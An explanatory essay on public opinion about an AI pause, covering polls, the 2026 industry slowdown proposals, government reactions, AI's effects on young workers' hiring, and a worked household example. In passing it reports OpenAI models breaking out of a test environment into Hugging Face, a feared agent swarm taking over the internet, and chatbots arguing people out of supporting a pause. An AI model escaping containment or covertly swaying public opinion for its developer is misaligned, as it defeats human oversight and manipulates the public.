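# How job, wealth, nationality, economic conditions, war and politics shape people's response to pressure against an AI pause

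## What is an AI pause, and what presses people to oppose one?

An AI pause is a deliberate halt in the development of more capable AI systems, either for a set time or until developers meet some condition. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies made a milder proposal, that their own industry should slow down, and the American and Chinese governments responded coldly. Polls in 2023 found that more Americans supported a pause than opposed one. Pressure against a pause comes from an economy that relies on AI investment, rivalry between states, campaign money, and AI systems that can themselves argue against it. People face this pressure in different circumstances. A chip engineer and a retired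 nurse, for example, have different things to lose from a pause and may trust different politicians on the subject.

### Pause, slowdown and regulation

The best-known proposal for a pause is still the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Other proposed pauses have no end date, or would begin only if a model failed a safety test, and someone who supports a six-month pause does not necessarily support these.

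A slowdown deliberately reduces the pace of AI development without stopping it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, called for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He specified that pacing does not mean halting training. Under his proposal, companies would take enough time over each model to make it safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

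Ordinary regulation sets rules for how companies build, test or sell AI. It may slow them down, but that is not its purpose. Pollsters have described it, for instance, as oversight by a federal agency, similar to how the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

People who support one of these do not always support the others. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked the same 2,444 US adults about two of them. It estimated that 70% of the population wanted an agency of that kind and 51% supported a pause, so at least 19% wanted the agency without supporting the pause. Democrats supported the agency more than Republicans and independents did, but views of the pause did not visibly differ by party. Rethink Priorities guessed that respondents might have pictured companies pausing voluntarily, without government involvement.

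Milder measures do not always attract more support. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reports that in a 2023 YouGov survey for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 72% of voters preferred slowing AI down, while only 56% supported the milder measure of a federal agency, with 14% against and 30% unsure. When YouGov asked for the same institute about a "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research, 49% supported it, according to a collection of polls by the research group AI Impacts. AI Impacts warns that the institute campaigns for caution. The institute presumably hoped for high numbers on all three questions, so the gaps between them are more informative than the levels.

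Amodei opposes a pause but supports a slowdown and ordinary regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but repeated the call for a slowdown and outlined legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators inside the companies, which are ordinary regulation. It would also set speed limits on AI that improves itself and pace the most advanced systems, which is a slowdown. A pollster who asked Amodei only about a pause would count him as an opponent, along with people who want no limits at all.

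### From the open letter to September 2026

The letter appeared on 22 March 2023. It had 27,565 signatures by early May and 31,810 in a later count on the Future of Life Institute's website. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults about it. YouGov told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed and what those leaders feared, but gave no opposing arguments. Of those polled, 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 13% opposed it.

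Support was lower with other wordings, though supporters still outnumbered opponents every time. Three other YouGov versions found 58% to 61% in support. Rethink Priorities told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed and that others disagreed, and found 51% in support, 25% opposed and 20% neutral. It attributed the drop to its more even-handed question. That may be right, but one of the YouGov versions also included a statement of opposition and still found 60% in support. Differences in how the pollsters recruited people, or in the answers they offered, may therefore explain some of the gap.

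It is unclear how much those supporters cared. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 72% said that in their daily lives they worried only a little or not at all about the negative effects of AI. The researchers raised the possibility of "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot because they were asked.

The laboratories kept training models. Amodei now argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because that year's models were too weak to reveal much about how a dangerous one might behave, so nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He thinks that by 2026 models had become a "gold mine" for this research.

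AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) describes how pressure for a slowdown built up inside the industry over the summer of 2026. In early June, Anthropic called for developers to slow or suspend their work. OpenAI then revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. In late July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

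Amodei published his essay four days later and gave two reasons for it. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face break-in led him to think that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. His plan has three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first. The Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) explains that the second might require the US government to waive antitrust law, because competitors aren't normally allowed to agree on how fast to work.

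Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said within hours that they agreed. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* records that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did too. But they agreed to less than the whole plan. Altman endorsed pacing and promised to let evaluators in, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right" and named no policy. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* is right not to count either statement as a full endorsement.

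President Trump turned the idea down the next day. He told reporters in Ireland that the warnings were exaggerated, and that America was leading China and should stay ahead because "whoever wins AI, wins". On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centers. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) also reports two different replies from his allies. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, argued that a moratorium, which Amodei had not proposed, would let China overtake the United States. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. He also told them to stop pretending that they needed permission, or that their motives were pure when a damaging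 cyberattack could leave them liable in court.

The Chinese reply is harder to classify. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presents this as a response to the calls for slowing down, and NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* concludes that China "rejected the plan". But Amodei's essay also asked Washington to keep advanced chips away from China, and the state-run Global Times was attacking that request when it called the essay a "Cold War playbook", in a passage reported in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Asked to elaborate, Guo said that China puts equal weight on development and security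 and that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026). That answer neither accepts nor rejects a slower pace. Beijing refused a slowdown combined with chip restrictions, but whether it would accept one without them remains open.

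On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Amodei and Musk, signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The promises are voluntary and don't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Trump had refused a slowdown two weeks earlier but now supported audits, the same split between proposals that the polls found in the public.

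### Four channels of pressure

Pressure against a pause means any incentive, argument or campaign that pushes people to oppose one and is produced by the AI boom or delivered by AI systems. It reaches people through four channels.

Economic dependence on AI can create pressure against a pause even if nobody campaigns against one. NDTV carries a Bloomberg Economics estimate that AI investment supplied about half of America's roughly 2% growth over the past year. If companies expect slower progress, they will probably build less, and builders, suppliers and pension savers who have never thought much about AI would lose money. Politicians feel this pressure too. The Los Angeles Times' *As vote nears, Trump’s AI gamble fuels economic uncertainty* reports that Trump privately worried public alarm about AI could jolt the stock market.

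Some people oppose a pause because of rivalry between states, arguing that whichever side stops first hands the lead to the other. This argument is strongest against a pause by one country alone and much weaker against one that both sides keep and can verify, but slogans usually leave out that distinction. Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'* quotes a post in which Trump combined the rivalry argument with the economic one. He wrote that the backlash against AI was happening only because America was so far ahead, and added "Don't kill the Golden Goose!"

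Campaign money can work without changing anybody's mind about AI. Companies and investors who oppose limits can pay for advertisements about other issues and still unseat a candidate who favours a pause, and other candidates will notice. The newest channel, persuasion by AI systems, works by changing people's minds. A chatbot can argue against a pause with one person at a time and, unlike a leaflet, answer that person's objections. The company that trained it may have a stake in whether a pause happens.

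### Self-interest, the country's interest and trusted leaders

A person's situation could change their response to this pressure in three ways. The first is self-interest, meaning how they think a policy will affect their own pay, savings and safety. The second is sociotropic judgement, a term from the study of voting for judging a policy by its expected effect on the whole country. The third is the elite cue, a position that followers adopt from a trusted leader or party.

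A hypothetical illustrator in Ohio has lost commissions to image generators, owns no shares and votes for Trump. On self-interest she should support a pause, since it would protect her remaining work and cost her little. Sociotropic judgement could lead her to support or oppose one. She will oppose a pause despite her own losses if she thinks the country's growth depends on AI or that China would race ahead, but support one if she thinks AI will do to millions of others what it did to her. If she takes her cue from the president, she will oppose a pause regardless of her lost commissions.

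The three accounts also differ on what would change her mind. If she found a well-paid job with a firm that builds data centers, only self-interest would give her a reason to turn against a pause. If China signed a pause that inspectors could verify, the sociotropic case against one would weaken, even though her pay stayed the same. If Trump reversed his position, someone who follows his cues would too, even if nothing else in her life had changed.

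In real cases, cues can conflict, as they did in September 2026 for anyone who admired both Trump and Musk. A single remark can also work in more than one way. When Johnson said on television that losing the race to China would threaten "every single American", he gave his party a cue, made a claim about the country and told each viewer that they were personally in danger. A viewer who came away opposed to a pause might not know which of these had persuaded them.

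### Opinions, changes of mind and actions

"Response" covers three things that need separate measurement: a person's opinion of a pause, how that opinion changes when they hear an argument, and what they do about it. The 2023 polls measured the first. They are weak evidence of the second, because one pollster's 69% and another's 51% came from different samples. They are also weak evidence of the third, because ticking "support" takes a few seconds and most people who ticked it weren't worrying much about AI. The AI company employees who petitioned for a slower pace were asking for something that might reduce the value of their own shares, so their signatures are better evidence of conviction than a poll answer is, although Sacks would reply that a slowdown might also spare their employers a lawsuit. Pressure can work on any of the three. For example, an advertising campaign against a pause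 can succeed without changing anyone's opinion of it, if the pause's supporters vote on petrol prices instead.

Most of the evidence on job, wealth, country and party consists of subgroup differences, which are gaps between the answers of two groups in a poll. Rethink Priorities found about one and a half times as much opposition to a pause among men as among women, but this does not show that being a man causes opposition. Men in the same poll also expected more good from AI, and people who expected good were especially likely to oppose a pause. Men and women may also differ in their jobs and savings. A survey experiment can isolate a cause. If researchers show the argument about China to a random half of their sample and show the other half nothing, the halves will differ in job, wealth and party only by luck, so a gap in their answers larger than luck would produce must come from the argument.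 But researchers cannot randomly assign jobs, wealth or nationalities. If the China argument moves both shareholders and tenants but moves shareholders more, they will know that it affected both groups, but the difference between the groups is still a subgroup difference, which owning shares may not have caused.

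## Who gains and who loses if AI development continues without a pause?

A person's gain or loss from a pause is the difference between how they would fare with it and without it, and AI would be in use either way. During a pause, firms could keep using the models they already have, and firms that use none could start. A translator who lost her clients to a 2025 model would not get them back. Existing models could also spread much further. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports, from a nationally representative survey of workers, that in most occupations fewer than half use generative AI. A pause would therefore protect jobs slowly and only in part. Share prices, however, could fall on the day a government announced a pause, because they depend on the profits that investors expect.

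### Shareholders, AI company staff and wage earners

Most American families own shares, but a small minority owns most of them. The Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances found that 58% of families held shares in 2022, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, and that the median holding among them was about $52,000. The Fed's Distributional Financial Accounts assign nearly nine-tenths of corporate shares and mutual funds to the wealthiest tenth of households, and about 1% to the poorer half. These figures count workplace pensions separately, so the true concentration is somewhat lower. If a pause cut share prices by 10%, a family with the median holding would lose about $5,200, and a family with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000.

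Nobody knows how far a pause would push down share prices. Chipmakers and data center builders would sell less. The effect on AI companies is harder to guess, because they would also stop paying to train their next models, and if the pause also bound their competitors, they could sell their current models for longer before a rival released a better one. A severe fall in share prices would also affect people who own no shares. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, warns that a sharp correction would have a major impact on US economic activity, though it also cites the International Monetary Fund's view that the risk of an AI bubble is lower than in the dot-com boom.

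AI company staff have more at stake than ordinary shareholders, because their salary and much of their savings often depend on the same firm. If a pause cut the company's value by a fifth, an engineer with $2 million in its shares would lose $400,000 and might also lose her job. A pension saver with an index fund is less exposed, because the fund also holds shares in hundreds of other companies.

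How much people who live on wages gain from AI depends on how much of the added income reaches them as pay. In the US national accounts, employees' pay and benefits make up about half of gross domestic income, down from about 58% in 1970. The rest includes profits, rent, interest and the earnings of the self-employed. Total pay can grow even as labour's share falls. If AI made the economy 10% larger, total pay would still rise unless that share dropped from 50% to below about 45.5%. Most of the decline since 1970 happened before ChatGPT existed, so it is weak evidence about AI's effects. But it does mean that a household with no company shares has a weaker claim on future growth than it would have had fifty years ago.

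### Young people entering exposed occupations

Economists who study AI and jobs usually start with occupational exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI can do or speed up. So far, the clearest signs of harm are among people in their early twenties who want to enter highly exposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable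 gap. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%.

Young workers lost ground because firms hired fewer of them. Departures fell, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. This affects how people see their own interests, because someone who loses a job to AI may well know it, but a graduate whose applications go unanswered can't tell whether to blame AI, interest rates or bad luck.

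Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, so how much of the gap AI caused remains uncertain. Two findings suggest that AI played a part. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms, and young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, with no such pattern where people use it as an assistant. However, exposed occupations employ many graduates, and adjusting for education shrinks the relative decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations from about 18 percentage points to about 9, which is only marginally distinguishable from chance. Graduate jobs may have suffered for some other reason, or AI may harm young workers by doing graduate work, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it should measure. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

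France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, compares hiring across occupations with different exposure to AI. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports the study's finding that permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds have fallen since November 2022 by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. This gap is 20.8 points, compared with 3.8 among people over 50. Hires of young people on all contracts fell by 22.1% in exposed occupations and rose by 1% in physical ones, so employers did not simply switch to temporary contracts.

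Permanent contracts also ended less often, and French dismissal rules may encourage firms to adjust by not replacing people who leave, according to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés*. Nearly 600 of the some 6,000 firms in the study used AI intensively, and their total employment did not fall significantly compared with the others'. But the economists measured AI use only at the start of 2026, long after the hiring gap had opened, so they can't establish that AI caused the gap.

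By contrast, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence in labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Between the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months before August 2026, the hiring rate for 15- to 29-year-olds fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs more vulnerable to AI substitution. If AI were the main reason young Canadians struggle to find work, hiring should have fallen more in the vulnerable jobs.

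I don't think this refutes the American and French results, and the details of the Canadian evidence don't require that conclusion.

Statistics Canada's young group starts at 15, so it includes teenagers with casual jobs, while the American one starts at 22. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the Canadian study, also names US tariffs and rapid population growth among the forces affecting hiring. These may have hurt jobs less exposed to AI enough to hide an effect of AI on more exposed jobs. In an earlier study, Statistics Canada found that the number of coding professionals under 30 had stagnated while the number aged 30 to 49 grew. Mehdi says hiring of coders may be weak because firms hired too many during the pandemic.

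Even in the United States, AI is probably the smaller cause of young people's difficulty finding work. Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis* describes a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study that attributed a 2.9-point rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to a shortage of openings, and 1.1 points to employers' shift towards AI-related roles and more specialised skills. A pause would leave the shortage in place, and might worsen it if investment fell.

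### Workers whose tasks AI speeds up or replaces

AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, or raise demand for workers by making them more productive. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine the total effect on employment. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (2026), Freund and Mann model how the same technology can raise one worker's wage and lower a colleague's.

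The model treats each occupation as a bundle of tasks. A worker has to do every task in the bundle that a machine doesn't do, including those she is bad at. She divides her time between them according to weights that add up to 1, and she has a separate level of skill at each. Leaving aside random shocks, her wage in a given occupation is:

log wage = the occupation's base level + the sum of (each task's weight × her skill at that task)

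Workers choose occupations partly by what they could earn, so they tend to end up in jobs that reward their strengths.

Now a machine takes over one task. The worker stops spending time on it, and the weights of her other tasks grow in proportion. In Freund and Mann's example, a job has four tasks with weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. When a machine takes the first, the other three weights become 0.5, 0.125 and 0.375. Her wage then changes as follows:

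change in log wage = change in the base level + old weight of the automated task × (her average skill at the remaining tasks − her skill at the automated task)

The base level reflects higher productivity, displaced labour and price changes, and it moves equally for everyone in the occupation. The second part depends on each worker's skills. Suppose one worker has a skill of 1 at the automated task and 0.5 at all the others. Her second part is 0.2 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.1, a pay cut of roughly 10%. A colleague with the opposite skills gets a rise of roughly 10%. In an earlier version of the paper, Freund and Mann (2025) gave the example of lawyers who specialise in documents losing when AI takes over document processing, while colleagues who are better with clients gain.

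To turn this into a projection, Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 task descriptions into 38 types and had a language model write time diaries to estimate how much of each type an occupation involves. They inferred people's skills from the wages and career choices of Americans in a long-running survey that began in 1979. They then assumed that AI automates the share of each task type that an earlier study had rated as fully automatable.

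On average, workers in occupations moderately exposed to AI gain and those in highly exposed ones lose, because people choose jobs that suit them. A worker can concentrate on what she does best if AI takes over a modest part of her work, but if it takes over most of it, she probably loses the part that drew her to the job. Outcomes vary widely, and the biggest gains and losses both fall on people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Some of the losers stay because AI has also lowered what they could earn in the jobs they would otherwise move to.

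Continued development could therefore turn winners into losers. A worker who gains while AI handles a fifth of her tasks may lose when a later model handles most of them. A pause would suit her best if it came between those two points. This is an inference from the model, which compares occupations under a single round of automation and does not follow one occupation through several. The model also assumes that everyone is employed, so it covers pay but not layoffs or graduates who never get hired.

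The projected gains go disproportionately to low earners, because AI reduces the reward for analytical skills, which are more common among the highly paid. Irish estimates are consistent with this. The Journal's *AI is ‘likely’ behind some slowdown in youth employment in Ireland* cites research by Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute, whose central scenario has 7% of current jobs disappearing, with middle- and higher-income households particularly exposed. In France, however, the most exposed workers are mainly office staff on modest pay, and nearly 63% of them are women, according to Clubic's *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*. In company administration and management, clerical employees earn an average of €13.10 an hour after deductions and score 96 out of 100 for exposure, while managers earn €29.70 and score 73. Managers would have scored higher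 if the French economists had not lowered the scores of tasks that need experience or human contact.

### Consumers and towns with data centers

Consumers gain from AI if it makes products cheaper or better, but prices may not fall much, so their gains may have to come from better products. Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. The firms expected AI to raise their productivity over the next three years, but they did not expect to cut their prices significantly. If the firms are right, much of the early gain will go to owners, or to staff who can bargain for it. A pause would leave consumers with today's AI products and delay any benefits from better models. Most people would lose little from that delay, but it could seriously harm a patient whose treatment depended on faster research.

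Towns that host data centers get construction work and tax revenue, but a finished data center needs few staff, and its neighbours may face higher electricity bills, noise and competition for water. During a pause, an existing data center could keep running today's models and paying taxes, but a planned one might never open, in which case the town would lose the expected revenue and residents would avoid these problems. Within a town, a farmer who hopes to sell land to a developer has more to lose from a pause than a tenant who pays the electricity bill.

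### An illustrative example of two households

Many people belong to several of these groups at once. The following example uses invented numbers to show how their interests can conflict.

Household A owns no shares and has a 20% chance of a job loss that would cost it $30,000, an expected loss of $6,000. Household B has the same chance of losing $60,000, an expected loss of $12,000, but it also owns $500,000 in shares. If a pause removed the job risk and otherwise affected only share prices, A would gain $6,000 and B would gain $12,000 minus whatever its shares lost. B would therefore lose on balance if the pause cut share prices by more than 2.4% ($12,000 / $500,000). Stock market falls of that size are ordinary, so B could have a financial reason to oppose a pause even though its expected loss from unemployment is twice A's.

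A real pause would remove only part of the job risk, because existing models would stay in use and people lose jobs for many other reasons. If it removed a quarter of the risk, B's benefit would shrink to $3,000, and a 0.6% fall in share prices would cancel it. A's benefit would shrink to $1,500. A has no shares to lose, but the pause would lower A's 20% risk of job loss by only five percentage points, so A would also lose overall if the pause set off a recession that raised that risk by more than five points.

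Expected losses also understate the stakes for a household without savings. *Job loss is not always a disaster* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) studied workers whose employers had closed and found that a small share suffered catastrophic losses, which heavily influenced the average. A might reasonably pay more than $6,000 to remove a risk of losing its home, while B could sell some shares to cover a loss.

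The calculation changes far more if a household considers the risk of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI. Suppose B would put the total loss from such a catastrophe at $10 million. If B believes a pause would lower its probability by 0.1 percentage points, the pause is worth $10,000 more to B. If B believes the reduction would be one percentage point, the pause is worth $100,000 more. The table shows the fall in share prices at which B would be equally well off with or without a pause.

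| Share of job risk that the pause removes | No weight on catastrophe | Catastrophe 0.1 points less likely | Catastrophe 1 point less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.4% | 4.4% | 22.4% |
| Half | 1.2% | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| A quarter | 0.6% | 2.6% | 20.6% |
| None | 0% | 2.0% | 20.0% |

The results differ much more between the table's columns than between its rows. Suppose a household with B's finances expects a pause to remove a quarter of its job risk and cut share prices by 2%. It would expect to lose $7,000 if it thinks a pause would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, but to gain $3,000 if it thinks a pause would lower the chance of one by 0.1 percentage points.

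## Does a person's job shape their view of a pause?

One would expect people whose jobs AI threatens to want it slowed down. Heinrich and Witko, in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, note that workers have often called for regulation to protect themselves from labour market threats. AI gives many white-collar professionals, who mostly gained from earlier technology, a reason to call for it too.

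The prediction could fail if exposed workers don't feel threatened. Those who do may want money or training rather than limits on AI, or may want to limit how their employer uses AI rather than what laboratories develop. Surveys cover the fear of job loss well, but the experiments mostly measured support for taxes, benefits and various limits on technology other than a pause.

### How likely workers think they are to lose their jobs

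For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,000 US workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. In the last wave, they asked everyone, including people who don't use AI at work, how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%. For comparison, workers in a 2024 New York Fed survey put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13%.

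These fears do not come from a wave of layoffs. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of AI on job postings or layoffs in exposed occupations. Other economists have measured losses, but mainly among people in their early twenties whom firms never hired.

The average is also a poor guide to the typical worker. People who don't use AI at work put their chance of losing their job to a machine by 2028 at 18% on average, but 53% of them put it below 5%. The other 47% must therefore have averaged between 33% and 38%. A campaign for or against a pause that appeals to job fears will matter to this large minority, but it probably won't interest the half who are hardly worried.

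Workers in occupations with high exposure to AI are slightly more afraid than other workers, giving an average of 21% compared with 16%. People who use AI at work are also more afraid. They gave an average of 25%, and each extra ten hours of use a week was associated with a rise of 3.2 percentage points, even among workers of similar background in the same broad occupation. The more fearful half of these users were more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics or designing technology, while the less fearful half were more likely to use it for writing.

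Hartley and colleagues think that workers learn what AI can do by watching it. A programmer who sees AI write good code has seen it do the central task of her job, while a manager who uses it to tidy up emails has only found a convenient tool. That is plausible, but fear could also lead workers to use AI, since a programmer who already expects it to replace her has a good reason to learn it. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* found that workers who were neutral about whether AI had made them more productive worried more about their jobs than workers with a firm view either way. This is hard to explain if fear simply grows with evidence of what AI can do, because the workers who had gained most from it should then have been the most worried.

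Politics may matter as much as occupation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 US adults from February and March 2026. Of those with jobs, 41% were somewhat or very worried that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours. The share was 50% among Democrats, 41% among independents and 32% among Republicans. Democrats may hold jobs that are more exposed to AI, or people may judge even their own job prospects partly through their politics. The survey can't separate these explanations, so when a poll finds that workers who are worried about AI want it regulated, their party could be the source of both views.

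Workers are also more pessimistic about other people's jobs than about their own. EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* reports that, of over 1,500 American workers surveyed, about 24% saw AI as a direct threat to their own career and 42% saw it as a threat to the availability or quality of jobs more broadly. If job fears produce support for a pause, much of that support could come from people who feel fairly safe themselves. Their support would reflect concern about jobs in general, so a pay rise or a secure contract would not necessarily change it.

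### Compensation, retraining and restriction

A worker who fears for her job can make three different demands. Compensation, such as unemployment benefits or a basic income, replaces lost income. Retraining prepares her for other work. Restriction limits the technology and covers a wide range of measures. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) sorts parliamentary speeches into similar categories and puts workplace safeguards, robot taxes and moratoria together under regulation and restriction.

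A pause would leave existing models in use, so it would mainly protect the jobs of workers whom today's models help but a later model could replace.

Many workers may be in that position. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) reports that workers favoured automating 46.1% of the 844 occupational tasks they rated, even after researchers had prompted them to consider job loss and reduced enjoyment. A bookkeeper who would gladly hand over her data entry doesn't necessarily want a model that can do the rest of her job. She could use AI every day and still support a pause without being hypocritical.

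Compensation is a poor substitute for a job that someone values for more than the pay. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind supported the study and is one of Jacobs's affiliations. A fifth of workers said they would stay in their job even if they could leave it for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. The share was similar across income groups, at 21% among low earners, 18% among middle earners and 22% among high earners. No realistic benefit would make up for the loss of such a job, so one might expect these workers to prefer restrictions on AI.

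Another of Jacobs's results makes this less certain. Workers who thought AI likely to automate their job asked for less money to give it up. Perhaps people value a job less when they expect to lose it, or perhaps pessimistic workers expect little from employers and governments. Either way, a threatened worker may plan to leave her job rather than defend it.

People's beliefs about AI also affect which policies they want. People who were optimistic about AI tended to favour education, retraining and financial help for workers over bans and heavy regulation, according to research described in PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. An optimist can therefore take the threat to jobs seriously and still oppose a pause, because they think society should help people through the change instead of delaying it.

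Politicians propose few restrictions on AI to help threatened workers, and almost no compensation. Chueri and Törnberg examined about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. When members proposed a response to AI's effects on work, 55.2% of the responses were about investing in AI and helping firms adopt it, 21.8% were about restriction, 20.6% about training and 2.3% about compensation. The largest topic within restriction, at 36.1%, was copyright and the protection of creative work and the media. An accounts clerk who wants AI slowed down would therefore find it harder than an illustrator would to find a politician who speaks for her. If she takes her cues from the politicians she hears most often, she will come away with the view that the country should adopt AI faster.

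### When workers learn that their job is at risk

Only experiments can show whether fear itself changes what people want. Most experiments on job threats are out of date because researchers ran them between 2019 and early 2024, when the AI that respondents had in mind could do far less than AI can now.

Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked 4,284 people in the US labour force how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was 35%. They then told a random part of the sample the average answer that workers in the same narrow occupation had given in 2020. They attributed this figure to experts at the University of Oxford for some people and to people in similar jobs for others. For example, a figure of 45% was 35 points worse than expected for a worker who had put her own risk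 at 10%, and 15 points better for a colleague who had guessed 60%.

Workers wanted more compensation after seeing a risk figure higher than their own estimate. Those who saw a figure 50 to 100 points higher wanted the average tax rate to be 4 percentage points higher, and they slightly more than doubled the basic income they thought the government should pay. These are large effects, but few workers can have seen a gap that wide. Even in food preparation and transport, among the most fearful occupations in the survey, workers put their risk at just under 50% on average. The effect was presumably much smaller for a worker who had underestimated her risk by 20 points.

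Bad news also raised support for government retraining programmes, yet it did not make workers more willing to retrain or change occupation. It did make them more willing to join a union, which matters for a pause because unions can campaign and can bargain over how quickly employers bring in new technology. But bad news also made people less inclined to vote in the next presidential election. Threatened workers may want the government to do more and yet be less likely to vote, which would help opponents of a pause even if they had not changed those workers' minds.

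Golin and Rauh concentrated on taxes, benefits, retraining and unions. People might have answered differently if they could have asked for slower technology instead. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes a 2022 experiment by Gallego and colleagues in which information about the risks of technology raised support for measures to slow technological change, but not for compensation. If this result holds up, researchers who ask threatened workers only about welfare will miss the policy many of them want most.

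But it may not hold up. In studies by Baobao Zhang, which Haslberger and colleagues also summarise, information about automation changed people's beliefs about the risk but not the policies they supported, even when it concerned their own job. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a video experiment registered in June 2026, should be a useful check because it measures support for AI regulation and redistribution in the same people.

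UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a later experiment in which Zhang and Anil Menon tested whether urgency makes a difference. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth read no forecast. The forecasts barely changed support for any policy, including limits on automation. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss, the opposite of what one would expect if people worried more about nearer threats.

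Menon and Zhang suggest that people found 2060 more believable. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. People may be unmoved by a threat even when they believe it is close, or they may not have believed in early 2024 that it was close. In the first case, support for limits would stay the same even as AI visibly improved. In the second, support could rise quickly once people found the forecasts believable.

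More recent evidence comes from managers, who can slow the use of AI at work without a law. For *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) showed about 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom one of three two-minute videos in November 2025. One video summarised evidence that AI displaces workers, another covered evidence that it raises productivity, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

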